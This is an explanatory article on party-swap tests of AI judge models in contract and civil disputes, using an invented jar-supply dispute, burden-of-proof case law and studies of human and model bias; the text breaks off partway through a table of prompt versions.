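# Party-swap tests of AI rulings in contract and civil disputes

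## What it means to swap the parties before an AI judge

In a party-swap test of an AI system that decides legal disputes, the tester runs the same dispute twice, swaps something about the two parties between the runs, and checks whether the winner changed when it should not have. The tester does not need to know who deserves to win, which makes the test useful in civil disputes, where lawyers often disagree about the right result.

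A civil dispute is between parties who disagree over money, property or a broken promise rather than a crime. The plaintiff takes the dispute to court. Its claim is what it asks for and the legal ground for asking. The defendant resists the claim, and the court's ruling decides who wins and what the loser must do. Arbitration is a private version of this process in which the parties agree to accept an arbitrator's decision, called an award.

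### How a language model comes to name a winner

A judge model is a language model asked to decide which party to a dispute should win. Often it is a general-purpose model, like those behind chatbots, set up as a judge only by a prompt. Suttle and Lillis (2026) print their full prompt in *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*. It tells the model to analyse how a US, English or Irish court should decide, then gives the facts, the central legal issue, and an argument of up to 300 words for each side. It asks the model to think step by step about which of two named parties should prevail, and to finish with a line containing only that party's name. Suttle and Lillis took that line as the ruling.

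This crude device works well. Across about 24,000 trials with 20 model set-ups, Suttle and Lillis threw out only 35 because the answer didn't end with a clear name, all from smaller models. Occasionally the name on the last line contradicted the reasoning above it, which matters more to anyone comparing rulings. They let those answers stand because correcting them would have meant rechecking every trial. A "ruling" in an experiment like this is therefore the name on the last line, and a few changed rulings may be slips in that line, with no change in the analysis.

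The disputes are hard cases, meaning ones on which competent lawyers disagree. They are 15 appeals, five each from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland, in which at least one judge dissented. Appeal judges are competent and are trying to get the law right, so a dissent is decent evidence that experts can reach opposite conclusions. Marking a model "correct" for siding with the majority would therefore not mean much.

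### Finding an error without an answer key

In *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023) proposed a way to detect mistakes when nobody can check whether a decision is correct. If a model's decisions break a rule that every correct set of decisions must obey, they contain a mistake. The method was meant for models that outperform people, but they also tried it on legal judgments. For example, a model that gives Argentina a 50% chance of winning the World Cup must give it at least a 50% chance of surviving the group stage. If it gives 40%, at least one of the two forecasts is wrong whatever happens at the tournament, though nobody can say which.

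A rule for testing consistency has two parts, *P* and *Q*. Whenever two inputs *x₁* and *x₂* stand in relation *P*, their true answers must stand in relation *Q*. The tester gives both inputs to the model *f* and checks whether *f(x₁)* and *f(x₂)* stand in relation *Q*. A failing pair proves that at least one answer is wrong, though both answers in a passing pair could still be wrong. For a party swap, *P* might be "the two prompts describe the same dispute and differ only in which party comes first", and *Q* would be "the same party wins both times".

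One chess test is nearly a party swap. Researchers swapped White's and Black's piece set-ups, left the rest of the game state unchanged, and compared how Leela Chess Zero, a superhuman chess engine, evaluated the two boards. The evaluations should match, so a person needs no chess skill to see that a mismatch is an error. On the engine's scale, which runs from −1 for a loss to 1 for a win, the two evaluations differed by more than 0.05 in only 0.4% of 400,000 positions, and by more than 0.25 in about one in ten thousand.

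There is a catch in carrying this over to law. Fluri and colleagues assume that a true answer exists even if nobody knows it. In a hard case that may be false; perhaps a careful judge could properly rule either way. A model that picks one party in the first run and the other in the second has then made no clear mistake in either ruling taken alone. The fault lies in the pair. The merits stayed the same between the runs, so something with no legal weight must have decided the outcome. (Or plain chance did. An identical prompt, run twice, can also produce two different winners, and a tester has to measure that repeat noise before blaming the swap.)

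### Alder Foods and Birch Glass

In an invented dispute, Birch Glass agrees to supply jars to Alder Foods by a fixed date for $30,000, and the contract makes the money due only if the jars arrive on time. Shortly before the date, Birch warns of a production problem, and Alder's buyer emails back that a short delay would be fine. The jars arrive nine days late, and Alder does not pay. Birch argues that the email extended the date, while Alder argues that it was only a courtesy. A lawyer could make a respectable case for either side.

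In the base version, Birch is the plaintiff, suing for the $30,000. The prompt names Birch first, gives Birch's argument first, and tells the facts from Birch's point of view. Suppose the judge model rules for Birch. The tester then makes one of four possible swaps to write a second version that differs in only one feature, so that the two versions form a matched pair.

| Exchange | The second version | Where Birch's win should go |
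|---|---|---|
| Role reversal | Alder sues, asking the court to declare that it owes nothing; Birch defends | Stays with Birch |
| Order reversal | Birch still sues, but Alder's name and argument come first | Stays with Birch |
| Narrator reversal | Birch still sues and still comes first, but the same facts appear as Alder's story of a late supplier | Stays with Birch |
| Identity exchange | The names trade places: Alder delivers the jars late and sues, and Birch is the buyer that has not paid | Moves to Alder |

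In the first row, Birch keeps the win only if the change of roles doesn't move the burden of proof, the rule on who loses when the evidence is evenly balanced. The names make the last row read a little oddly, since a food company now sells jars to a glassmaker. Calling the parties Alder Ltd and Birch Ltd would avoid that.

A flip is a change of winner that the exchange does not justify. In the base version, the model ruled for Birch Glass, the late seller. After a role, order or narrator reversal, it has flipped if its last line reads "Alder Foods". After an identity exchange, Birch Glass is the buyer, so the model has flipped if the last line still reads "Birch Glass". If *x* is the base version, *x′* is the changed version and *f* gives the party named in the last line, the first three exchanges require *f(x′) = f(x)*, and the identity exchange requires *f(x′)* to be the other party.

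A tester who records the winner's role instead of the winner's name can easily miss a flip. Suppose a judge model favours plaintiffs. It names Birch when Birch sues and Alder when Alder sues, which is a flip. But a spreadsheet column headed "winning role" would show "plaintiff" both times, and the model would look consistent. Asking for a name, as Suttle and Lillis did, avoids this mistake.

The same plaintiff-favouring model passes the identity exchange. This exchange swaps the names throughout the text, so Alder becomes the seller, the plaintiff, the first speaker and the narrator. The model rules for the plaintiff again, the win moves to Alder, and the test shows no bias. The identity exchange can detect a preference for a particular name, such as that of a well-known company. It cannot replace the other three exchanges or be replaced by them.

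Features also tend to change together in ordinary legal writing. Lawyers usually put the plaintiff first, so a tester who makes Birch the defendant may also move it into second place without noticing, and a flipped ruling could then come from either change. Even reversing the order of the arguments can change two things at once. In the Suttle and Lillis template, the party whose argument comes first is also named first in the closing question, so reversing the order changes both the arguments and the question.

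### Where AI already has a hand in rulings

Courts that have taken a public position in 2026 tend to require that a human decide who wins. In England and Wales, the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's position is set out in the *Position Statement on the Judicial use of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) from Sir Colin Birss, the lead judge for AI. Its central restriction, quoted in Legal Cheek's *Judiciary gives AI cautious thumbs-up (but draws line at robot judges)* (2026), is that AI tools "must not determine the outcome of a case". The responsible judge must also review and approve every AI output that goes into judicial work. In an August order, Judge Sarah Smith of Illinois permits AI for editing and summaries and promises that her decisions are "never delegated to AI", as National Law Review's *Illinois Judge's Standing Order on AI Use Marks a Shift* reports. She also uses a commercial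 tool to look for weaknesses in holdings, which is closer to the merits than proofreading is.

Elsewhere, judges are using AI before the rules are settled. South Africa's judges resolved in July to finalise a draft policy that keeps human decision-making central. *AI takes the bench before the rulebook is ready* (Mawson, 2026) reports that the policy was still a draft in October, by which time one judge had already used ChatGPT to reconcile car payments. Mihalovich and Johnson (2026) report in *Jueces de California están probando un nuevo asistente judicial con inteligencia artificial* that judges in California are testing an AI assistant, and that litigants will not know whether it is reviewing their case. Lord Sales, deputy president of the UK Supreme Court, suggested that courts may eventually accept automated decisions in low-value civil disputes, especially where the parties agree, according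 to *AI искове, AI съдия* on the Bulgarian news site Actualno.

Arbitration has moved faster. The American Arbitration Association and its international division (AAA-ICDR, 2025) announced in November 2025 that their "AI arbitrator" was open for two-party construction disputes that can be settled on documents alone, without a hearing. Mondaq's *Keeping Up With The Machines* (2026) reports that the developers trained it on more than 1,500 annotated construction awards and that its dedicated rules took effect in February 2026. Both parties must opt in. They file their arguments and evidence, the system summarises them, and the parties correct the summaries. A human arbitrator reviews the summaries and the issues, the system generates a legal analysis and drafts a proposed award, and the human revises and issues it. AAA-ICDR claims savings of 35–45% in cost and 20–25% in time, which National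 Law Review's *The AI Arbitrator Is Here* (2026) attributes to early testing.

The AAA-ICDR says on its product page, *AI Arbitrator*, that a human arbitrator always decides the outcome. But *Judge Dread?* (Suttle, 2026) quotes the association's chief technology officer as saying that the whole concept is to "let the AI lead", with a human there to review and validate. The two statements can both be true on paper, but neither shows how often the human changes the winner in the draft, which is what matters in practice. Lord Sales warned that the human in the loop may gradually become a rubber stamp.

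Some arbitrators may have relied on AI without any such scheme. Suttle reports that the Quebec courts annulled an award that appeared to be largely AI-drafted. In California, a claimant who lost to the games company Valve alleges that the arbitrator had AI software write the award. The court had not yet ruled when Globes' *Can AI "illusions" invalidate an arbitration award?* described the case.

The dispute between Birch and Alder is the kind AAA-ICDR hopes to take on next. Didia's slide deck *AI in Arbitration* (February 2026) lists commercial cases among the planned extensions. *Arbitration* (2026), a briefing from the law firm Dechert, reports the association's view that straightforward, contract-driven disputes may suit the tool and that disputes with live witnesses do not. The briefing also describes a companion product, the Resolution Simulator, which uses the same AI reasoning to give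 a single party a non-binding forecast before it files. Narrator reversal is directly relevant to that product because one side prepares the file. The simulator might also let outsiders run swaps. The arbitration service itself hardly allows this, because parties see the AI's summaries of the case but never its analysis of the key issues or its draft award.

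## When exchanging plaintiff and defendant should leave the winner unchanged

Exchanging plaintiff and defendant is the swap most likely to produce a false alarm. The order of the parties' names should not affect a ruling, but the law sometimes requires courts to treat plaintiffs and defendants differently. A judge model that follows the law may therefore change its ruling when the roles change, and a tester who counts that as a flip would be mistaking a correct answer for an error.

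### One debt, two lawsuits

In the base version of the jar dispute, Birch Glass sues Alder Foods for the $30,000 price. If Birch wins, the court orders Alder to pay. If Alder wins, the court dismisses the claim and Alder keeps its money.

In the reversed version, Alder asks for a declaration that it owes nothing. A declaration states the parties' rights without ordering anyone to do anything. The court makes the declaration if Alder wins and refuses it if Birch wins.

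Both lawsuits depend on whether the buyer's email extended the delivery date. If it did, the jars arrived in time and Alder owes the price. Otherwise, they arrived late and Alder owes nothing under this contract. A judge who believes the email extended the date should rule for Birch in both lawsuits, and one who thinks it was only a courtesy should rule for Alder in both.

The two lawsuits can end in different remedies even when Birch wins both. A court that refuses Alder's declaration hasn't ordered Alder to pay anything, so Birch may still have to seek payment. A tester who compares remedies could therefore mistake "Alder must pay $30,000" and "claim dismissed" for opposite rulings. Comparing the winners' names avoids this problem too. Another option is to let Birch counterclaim, meaning that it brings its own claim for the price inside Alder's lawsuit. The money at stake is then the same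 in both versions, but the roles aren't fully reversed because Birch is a defendant who is also suing.

### When the judge cannot decide

If the judge hears all the evidence and still can't say whether the email extended the date, the burden of proof settles the case. A leading American authority is *Schaffer v. Weast* (2005), a U.S. Supreme Court case about a disabled child's schooling. Justice O'Connor's majority opinion noted that lawyers have used "burden of proof" for two different things. The burden of production is the duty to present evidence at a given stage of the case. The burden of persuasion determines which party loses if the evidence is evenly balanced, and it is the one that matters for role reversal.

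Let *p* be the probability, on all the evidence, that the email extended the date. Civil courts usually ask whether a fact is more likely than not. If Birch has the burden of proof, Birch wins when *p* > ½. If Alder has it, Alder must show that the email did *not* extend the date, so Alder wins when 1 − *p* > ½, and Birch wins when *p* ≥ ½. The burden therefore changes the winner only when *p* = ½.

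| Probability that the email extended the date | Winner if Birch sues and has the burden | Winner if Alder sues and has the burden |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | Birch | Birch |
| 0.5 | Alder | Birch |
| 0.4 | Alder | Alder |

No judge measures *p* exactly, so there is probably a band around ½ in which a judge would call the evidence even. A tester can't see how wide a particular model's band is, but does know which way a legitimate change must go, because taking the burden of proof off Birch can only help Birch. So Birch may properly lose as plaintiff and win as defendant, in which case the defendant wins both times. If Birch wins as plaintiff and loses as defendant, the plaintiff wins both times, and a burden that rests on plaintiffs cannot explain that result.

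The litigation in *Schaffer* included something close to a natural experiment on this point. Brian Schaffer's parents thought that their school district's plan for him was inadequate. They put him in a private school and asked for a hearing, seeking compensation for the cost. The administrative law judge found the evidence close, put the burden on the parents, and ruled for the school district. A federal district court then said that the burden belonged to the district. The same administrative judge reconsidered the case, found the evidence in "equipoise", meaning exactly balanced, and ruled for the parents. The parents were the ones complaining both times, so their role never changed. The burden moved and the winner moved with it. (A higher court had just corrected the judge on the law, so this was hardly a blind experiment.)

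Ties like that are rare. The U.S. Supreme Court remarked in *Schaffer* that very few cases would be in equipoise. Justice Breyer agreed in his dissent and thought that judges rarely hesitate to decide even close cases on the merits. The hearing in *Schaffer* ended in a tie despite ten witnesses, six of them qualified as experts, and more than 50 exhibits, but most hearings with that much evidence won't.

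Testers like to use hard cases, but whether these make ties much more common depends on what makes them hard. The burden of persuasion deals with doubt about evidence. In the appeals that Suttle and Lillis used, the prompt supplies the facts, and the disagreement is about how the law applies to them. Two judges can disagree on a legal question without either thinking the evidence is evenly balanced. The jar dispute falls between these two kinds of case, since the email's meaning depends partly on what the buyer intended, which is at least partly a question of fact. A tester who wants to rule out the burden as an excuse should state the facts as settled and leave only a legal question open.

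### Whether the burden moves with the role

The burden causes trouble only if it changes hands when the parties do, and the American cases don't all point the same way.

In *Schaffer*, the U.S. Supreme Court started from the default rule that plaintiffs bear the risk of failing to prove their claims. Drawing on a standard work on evidence, it reasoned that the plaintiff generally wants to change the present state of affairs and so should bear the risk of failing to persuade. The Court applied the rule to whichever side asks for relief, so parents have the burden when they challenge a school's plan, and a school district has it when it challenges one. In that kind of hearing, reversing the roles moves the burden to the other party.

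A defendant may, however, have to prove an affirmative defence, which is a reason it should not be liable even if the plaintiff's basic story is true. For instance, if Alder said it had already paid for the jars, Alder would usually have to prove it. Courts have occasionally put the burden for a whole claim on the defendant, though the majority in *Schaffer* called it extremely rare to do so at the outset.

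In *Schaffer*, Justice Ginsburg would have placed the burden on the school district because it had better access to information, more expertise, and a legal duty to provide the education. Under her view, the burden would have stayed on the district even if it and the parent had swapped roles. Justice Breyer would have left the choice to the states, which already had different rules. According to him, Alaska, Connecticut and Delaware put the burden on the school district, while Indiana and Kentucky put it on the party bringing the challenge. The expected result of a role reversal can therefore differ between two American states even when the facts and the main legal question are the same.

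According to SCOTUSblog's *Medtronic, Inc. v. Mirowski Family Ventures, LLC*, the Supreme Court ruled unanimously in January 2014 on a request for the kind of declaration Alder wants. It held that when a licensee, someone who pays to use a patented invention, sues the patent owner for a declaration that its products don't infringe the patent, the owner must still prove that they do, even though the owner is the defendant.

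The jar dispute has the same structure. Birch says that Alder owes it money, Alder denies it, and Alder sues first to get the denial confirmed. If a court applied the *Medtronic* rule for infringement to the debt, Birch would have to prove that the price was due, whichever party sued. This is an argument by analogy, since the holding concerns patents, but the reasoning behind the default rule in *Schaffer* also supports it. Alder is nominally the plaintiff, but it wants to keep the $30,000 it already has, not change the present state of affairs.

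On that view, Alder wins whether it is defendant or plaintiff, even when the evidence is perfectly balanced, because Birch hasn't proved its claim. A tester who relies on this should still write the burden into both prompts, in words such as "Birch must show that the email extended the date". Otherwise a model that applies the general rule about plaintiffs may change its ruling for a reason that a lawyer could defend.

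### An English rule that favours whoever is defending

English law has an exception unrelated to the burden of proof. In *Holman v. Johnson* (1775), a seller in Dunkirk sued for the price of tea that the buyer had meant to smuggle into England. Lord Mansfield explained that no court will help someone whose claim is founded on an immoral or illegal act. He said the defendant benefits from this rule by accident, and that if the parties changed sides, the other one would benefit. Where both are equally at fault, the defendant is in the stronger position.

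He was describing a role reversal in which the winner should change. If Birch and Alder had both agreed to an illegal sale, Birch would lose if it sued for the price, and Alder would lose if it sued to recover a deposit. The court would refuse to help whichever party sued, without deciding that either deserved to win.

The tea seller won the case because he had known about the smuggling plan but took no part in it, and the sale was complete and lawful at Dunkirk. The rule applies only if both sides are at fault, so it may not apply to a prompt that only mentions illegality in the background. The decision is also 250 years old, so anyone writing a test under English law should check how the courts treat illegal contracts today. It is easier to leave illegality out of the dispute.

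This exception and the ordinary burden on plaintiffs can each explain why the defendant wins both times, but not why the plaintiff does. If a judge model sides with whoever sues, the tester can therefore rule out both and check first for random variation between repeated runs.

### Who sued first and who broke the contract first

It is easy to confuse who went to court first with who did wrong first. The order of the wrongs can change the merits because, in many legal systems, a serious breach by one side can free the other from its own duties. A judge therefore has to know who broke the contract first.

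In the original story, the jars arrive nine days late and Alder then refuses to pay. Suppose instead that Alder announces a week before the delivery date that it will never pay for the jars. Birch stops production, changes its mind, and delivers late. Birch now has a much better case, because Alder abandoned the deal while Birch could still have performed on time. This change creates a different dispute instead of swapping the parties, so if the ruling moves from Alder to Birch, the model may have done what a good judge would do.

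This can happen by accident, because a declaration lawsuit naturally begins with Alder denying that it owes anything, and a careless rewrite may place that denial before the late delivery. The safest fix is to put the same dated events in both versions: the warning, the email, the delivery, and Alder's refusal to pay. Only the date and author of the court filing should change.

Filing first usually has no such effect on the merits. It may influence which court hears the case, and a party that files after a time limit can lose its claim. But Alder's filing before Birch is not evidence of what the buyer's email meant. In the *Medtronic* situation, the licensee sues, but the patent owner still has to prove infringement. A judge model might nevertheless treat suing as a sign that the plaintiff has a real grievance, or a request for a declaration as a sign that the plaintiff has something to hide.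 Role reversal is meant to detect inferences like these.

The table gives the expected results for the four exchanges, along with two changes that a tester might mistake for them.

| What changes between the versions | Expected result | Legitimate exception |
|---|---|---|
| Roles, with the burden staying on the same party | Same winner | Both parties are equally at fault in an illegal deal, under the rule in *Holmann v. Johnson* |
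| Roles, with the burden moving to the new plaintiff | Same winner | The evidence is evenly balanced, in which case the defendant may win both times; or the deal is illegal, as above |
| The party listed or heard first | Same winner | None on the merits |
| The party telling the story | Same winner | The retelling adds, drops or alters a relevant fact |
| The parties' names throughout the facts | The win moves to the other name | A name brings a relevant fact with it, such as that one party is a public body |
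| The date of filing only | Same winner | One filing date misses a legal time limit |
| The party that broke the contract first | No fixed expectation | Not a party swap, because the merits have changed |

### What a legal role does to people

Much of the research on people concerns the effects of taking a side. In *Self-Serving Assessments of Fairness and Pretrial Bargaining*, Loewenstein, Issacharoff and colleagues (1993) had undergraduates and law students at two universities simulate settlement talks over a motor vehicle accident. Participants favored their own side both when predicting what the claim was worth and when judging what settlement would be fair. Talks were more likely to fail when this bias was larger.

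In the experiment, Loewenstein and colleagues found that each side made errors in its own favour. This challenged a popular theory of why lawsuits go to trial, which holds that the two sides make honest mistakes about what a case is worth because they have imperfect information. If so, sharing information should bring their estimates closer. But more information won't necessarily correct the errors Loewenstein and colleagues found, because each side can also read the new facts in its own favour.

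Training in law doesn't seem to remove the effect. In *More Than a Feelin'*, Eigen and Listokin randomly assigned law students in moot court competitions (practice appeals) to one side of a case. The students came to believe that the evidence and the moral arguments strongly supported their assigned side. In *The Role of Need for Cognitive Closure*, Stark and Milyavsky studied who is most susceptible. They randomly assigned 468 students from twelve American law schools to represent the plaintiff or the defendant in a simulated injury case, then compared the students' predictions and ideas of a fair settlement with how strongly each student preferred clear answers to ambiguity.

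All of these people were litigants or advocates, and the findings show that being on one side of a dispute can change how a person sincerely sees the facts. The nearest parallel in AI is a model whose input reveals which party its user is. Because a judge has no side, the findings don't show that judges rule differently when the parties change roles.

Research on real judges has concentrated on framing, or describing the same outcome as a gain or as a loss. In *Inside the Judicial Mind*, Guthrie, Rachlinski and Wistrich (2001) tested 167 federal magistrate judges for five common mental illusions. Framing was one of the five, according to the introduction as quoted by Above the Law. Framing is tied to legal roles because a plaintiff weighing a settlement offer usually chooses between a certain gain and a gamble on a larger one, while the defendant chooses between a certain loss and the risk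 of a larger one. An apparent effect of being the plaintiff could therefore be an effect of thinking about gains.

Gilliland and Dunn (2008), in *Decision making in civil disputes*, separated the effect of role from the effect of framing by writing four scenarios that covered every combination of plaintiff or defendant with a positive or negative frame. Participants playing litigants were more willing to settle when the frame was positive, whichever role they had, and a second experiment gave the same result. A party-swap test can also mix up role and framing. "Birch asks to recover $30,000" and "Alder asks to be free of a $30,000 debt" differ in role, but also in whether the plaintiff stands to gain money or to avoid losing it. A tester who finds a flip between them can't tell which difference caused it without running the other combinations.

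A contract experiment described by researchers on the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy comes closer to a party swap than any of these. Judges had to decide whether to cancel a sale in which neither party knew the item's real value or had made any promises about it. Some judges saw a disappointed buyer and others a disappointed seller. The legal doctrine, mutual mistake, makes no distinction between buyers and sellers. But 82% of the judges who considered a buyer favoured cancelling, against 41% of those who considered a seller. The researchers found the same effect in a group of elite arbitrators. Their explanation is that upholding the contract gives the buyer a loss, whereas the seller only misses out on a gain.

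If the two groups of judges were otherwise alike, between 41% and 77% of judges would have changed their answers had they seen both versions. The minimum is the gap between the groups. The maximum would occur if 59% of the judges would cancel the contract only for a buyer and 18% only for a seller, which still leaves a gap of 41 points. Each judge gave only one answer, so the experiment can't show where in this range the true figure lies. A judge model can rule on both versions in separate runs, with no memory of the other, so a tester can count the changes directly.

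The result is large, but legal role doesn't explain it. The disappointed party wants to escape the contract in both versions, and the only change is whether that party bought or sold. *Gains, Losses, and Judges* (Rachlinski and Wistrich, 2018) reports eight framing studies with more than a thousand judges, and the experiment seems to belong to that research. It warns testers about exchanging identities as much as reversing roles, because turning Alder from a buyer into a seller may be neutral under the contract and still change how the judge sees the loss.

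### What model experiments have varied instead

A clean test of role reversal on a judge model would make Birch the defendant without changing the facts, the order of the names, the narrator, the quality of the arguments or the burden of proof. None of the most similar experiments does quite this. Suttle and Lillis's supplementary test has a similar form, but it reverses the order of the parties and their arguments, not who is suing. *Legal Fact Prediction* (2024) likewise describes an experiment that changes whose evidence comes last.

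Another experiment in *Legal Fact Prediction* compares predicted judgments as the plaintiff's items of evidence increasingly outnumber the defendant's. Two closed-source models became less likely to predict that the plaintiff would lose, while the open-source models became more likely to. Suppose Birch, the plaintiff, has six documents and Alder has two. Swapping their roles gives the defendant more documents, and a model that treats extra documents differently depending on whether the plaintiff or the defendant submitted them may then pick a different winner. That would be a fault, but it wouldn't show a general preference for plaintiffs or defendants. Giving the two parties equal numbers of documents would make the result easier to interpret.

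The quality of the advocates can cause similar confusion. In *Civil Court Simulation with Large Language Models* (2026), models play the plaintiff, the defendant and the judge. In the standard set-up, Qwen3.5-27B argues for both sides and Kimi-K2.5 judges. Giving the plaintiff a stronger model raised the simulation's total score to 5.82, while giving the defendant the stronger one lowered it to 4.91. The total score does not count wins, so this difference is not evidence of a bias towards plaintiffs. The paper attributes it to the plaintiff's role in a civil case, since a clear plaintiff spells out the claims, the remedies and who is supposed to be responsible for what.

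If that is right, good advocacy may help a plaintiff more than a defendant. Suppose Birch, the plaintiff, has a better-written argument than Alder, the defendant. After the swap, Alder's argument introduces the case, and the ruling could change because the judge model has a poorer account of the dispute to work from.

Some experiments change the model's role instead of swapping the parties. *Modeling Motivated Reasoning in Law* (2025) has models summarise Swiss court cases. In private-law cases, a model writes as a judge, as the plaintiff's attorney, as the other side's attorney, or with no role at all. To check the automatic scoring, three people with Swiss legal training rated how well summaries of ten cases, five criminal and five private, covered the key facts and the legal reasoning. In the private cases, they also judged whether each summary favoured the plaintiff. This design is much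 closer to the moot court experiment than to a party swap. A model that slants its summary when told to act for the plaintiff may be following the prompt, but a slant from a model writing as a judge is a different problem because the model was not given a side. The neutral summaries are needed to distinguish the two.

Other researchers have changed facts about a party. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) gave GPT-4o a simulated war crimes appeal that 31 American federal judges had already decided in an earlier experiment. They varied how sympathetic the defendant seemed and whether the lower court had followed precedent. Precedent strongly affected GPT-4o's decisions and sympathy did not, whereas the human judges were influenced by sympathy but not by precedent. Prompts designed to make the model behave more like a human judge didn't work.

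A criminal appeal is weak evidence about who should win a contract case, but the contrast is a reason not to apply figures from human judges to AI models. The 41-point gap between buyers and sellers is evidence about judges and arbitrators. A judge model might show a smaller gap, none, or one in the opposite direction.

Models also differ greatly from each other on contract questions. Rizner and Krzus (2025), in *The AI's Philosophy of Contract*, collected 158,388 decisions from five leading systems on whether a party should break a contract when breaking it and paying for the breach would be more profitable. On identical facts, the systems' rates of recommending a breach ranged from 3.9% to 100%. Telling a model to act as an attorney shifted the advice in opposite directions for different model families. Although the models were advising a party rather than judging one, the differences are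 large enough that a tester who finds no effect of legal role in one judge model should repeat the test on another before trusting it.

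## Writing matched versions of one dispute

If two versions of a dispute differ in anything besides the feature the tester meant to reverse, the tester can't attribute a change of winner to that feature. Most of the work in a party-swap test therefore happens before the tester prompts any judge model. The tester picks a dispute, fixes its facts and legal question, writes each side's account, and only then makes the reversals.

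### Choosing the case

The dispute has to be close enough that a slight bias could change who wins. If Birch had delivered on time and Alder had simply refused to pay, almost any judge model would rule for Birch in every version, and the test would not reveal a slight preference for the first-listed party.

In *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions*, Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025) found close disputes by selecting US federal appeals court decisions in which a three-judge panel split two to one. They dropped opinions under 10,000 characters, because short split decisions tend to be decided on simple procedural points, and those over 50,000, because the issues are too complex for a short summary. About 13,000 decisions since 1950 meet their criteria, and they used 500. Suttle and Lillis drew their American cases from this set and applied the same method to English and Irish appeals.

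Someone testing contract rulings can't just reuse the 500 questions, because they probably include few disputes like the one over the jars. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme also dropped lawsuits that reach federal court only because the parties come from different states. Those lawsuits depend on state law, which varies, and ordinary American contract law is mostly state law. Of the 24 questions on which all three of their main models gave inconsistent answers, ten were criminal and none was listed as a contract case. A tester could restore the dropped cases and name the state in the prompt, or look for dissents in state appeal courts.

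Published cases bring another problem because a model may have memorized who won. It can then name that party in every version and look perfectly consistent without weighing the arguments. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme assumed that their models had been trained on the original opinions, so they changed the names of people and companies. They didn't test whether this prevents recognition, and the sample question they print keeps other details that could identify the case. These include the Colorado setting, the lawyers who want to advertise to people facing traffic and alcohol charges, and the citations to real precedents.

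Their models agreed with the actual court only 46% to 54% of the time, which suggests they were not reciting remembered outcomes. But those models date from 2024, and newer ones may recognise more cases. Very recent decisions are safer, and an invented dispute like the one over the jars is safer still. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (Van Nuenen and Sachdeva, 2026) used online posts from early 2025 for its non-legal dilemmas to reduce the overlap with training data. A tester can also ask the judge model, in a separate run, which real case the facts come from. A correct answer is a good reason to drop the case, though a wrong answer doesn't prove that the model has no memory of it.

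### Fixing the facts and the legal question

The facts should exist as a dated list before either side has a story. With some invented dates, the jar dispute looks like this:

- 2 March: Birch Glass agrees to supply jars to Alder Foods by 1 June for $30,000. Alder owes the money only if the jars arrive on time.
- 20 May: Birch warns Alder of a production problem.
- 21 May: Alder's buyer replies by email that a short delay would be fine.
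- 10 June: The jars arrive.
- 30 June: Alder tells Birch that it will not pay.

The legal question comes next, "Did the buyer's email extend the delivery date?", along with the line that keeps the burden of proof on Birch, "Birch must show that the email extended the date". All of this stays the same in every version. A question such as "Can Alder avoid paying?" would be worse, because a tester who reverses the roles will be tempted to turn it into "Can Birch recover the price?", which changes the wording as well as the roles.

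Rewording a question alone can change a model's answer. Purushothama, Min and colleagues (2025), in *Prompting from the bench*, gave 15 models 138 hypothetical insurance claims and asked in nine different ways whether the policy covered the loss. One wording replaced "yes or no" with "no or yes". Others added a "not" or asked whether the model agreed with a statement. All nine wordings produced the same judgment in only nine of the 2,070 combinations of model and claim.

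That figure understates how well models would do in a sensible test. Most of the models were small or old, and some of the wordings would confuse a person, such as asking whether the model disagrees that John is not covered. Still, GPT-4, whose answers matched human ones best, reached the same conclusion under every wording for only five of the 138 claims. A tester has to use the same wording throughout, even if it isn't perfect.

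### Two accounts of the same facts

Each party now gets its own account. Christian and Mazor (2026) did this for 60 everyday disputes in *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*. Each dispute started from a set of objective facts and had a paragraph for each party's point of view. Every prompt included both paragraphs in full.

Including both parties' accounts in every version prevents a common fault, in which the versions contain different facts. Suppose Alder's account mentions that it had to throw away a batch of sauce because it had no jars, and Birch's account leaves this out. If each version contained only the narrator's account, the spoiled sauce would appear in only one version, and the ruling might change for a good reason.

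Single words can also imply extra facts. "The jars arrived nine days after the original date" suggests that a later date had replaced the first one, which Birch has to prove. "The buyer replied politely that a short delay would be fine" suggests that the reply was a mere courtesy, which is Alder's whole case. Job titles can cause problems too. In *When Names Change Verdicts*, Basu and Chakraborty (2026) found that changing the source's credentials, but not the underlying figures, changed about 23% of the investment recommendations made by 11 models. If the email comes from "the buyer" in one account, it shouldn't come from "Alder's head of procurement" in the other, especially as a senior employee may have more legal power to change a contract.

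The accounts should be equally long, but a word limit doesn't ensure that they make the same number of points. Under Suttle and Lillis's 300-word cap, one of the models writing the arguments averaged 4.3 separate points and another 3.5. Some judge models favoured the side with more points and others the side with fewer. Counting the points afterwards doesn't work well either, since two research assistants who counted them in 50 arguments agreed on the number for only one argument. It is easier to number the points in the prompt and give each side three.

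Blair-Stanek and Van Durme told the model that wrote their summaries to present both sides' best arguments with equal strength and not to hint at how the court had ruled. The instruction is sensible, but equal strength is hard to verify. When two law graduates compared pairs of arguments for Suttle and Lillis, they agreed on which was more persuasive in 100 of 180 pairs, and they would have agreed in about 90 by chance.

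The two sides' arguments don't need to be equally strong for a pair to be valid. If Birch has the better argument, it has the better argument in every version, so the imbalance can't explain why the winner changed. But it does make the test less sensitive, because the dispute is easier to decide and the model may stick with the stronger side despite a real bias. Something like this may have happened with the 500 summaries. The three main models agreed with each other 70% to 79% of the time, far more often than with the courts. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme suggest, as one explanation, that summarising a case tilts it towards one party.

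The accounts should not contain the words "plaintiff" or "defendant". Suppose Birch's argument includes the sentence "The plaintiff delivered the jars within the extended time." After a role reversal the plaintiff is Alder, so the food company now appears to have delivered jars to itself. A good model may work out what happened, but it is now comparing a muddled argument with a clear one. "The seller", "the buyer" and the parties' names are safe. It also helps to search for "claimant", "respondent" and "counterclaim", and for phrases like "as explained above", which become wrong when the order changes.

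### Eight versions of the jar dispute

Role, order and narrator each have two settings, so a fully crossed design uses all 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 combinations. The headers below are the opening lines of the eight prompts.

| Version | Header |
|---|---|
| 1 | Parties: Birch Glass (plaintiff) and Alder Foods (defendant). Claim: payment of $30,000. File submitted by Birch Glass. |
| 2 | Parties: Birch Glass (plaintiff) and Alder Foods (defendant). Claim: payment of $30,000. File submitted by Alder Foods. |
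| 3 | Parties: Alder Foods (defendant) and Birch Glass (plaintiff). Claim: payment of $30,000. File submitted by Birch Glass. |
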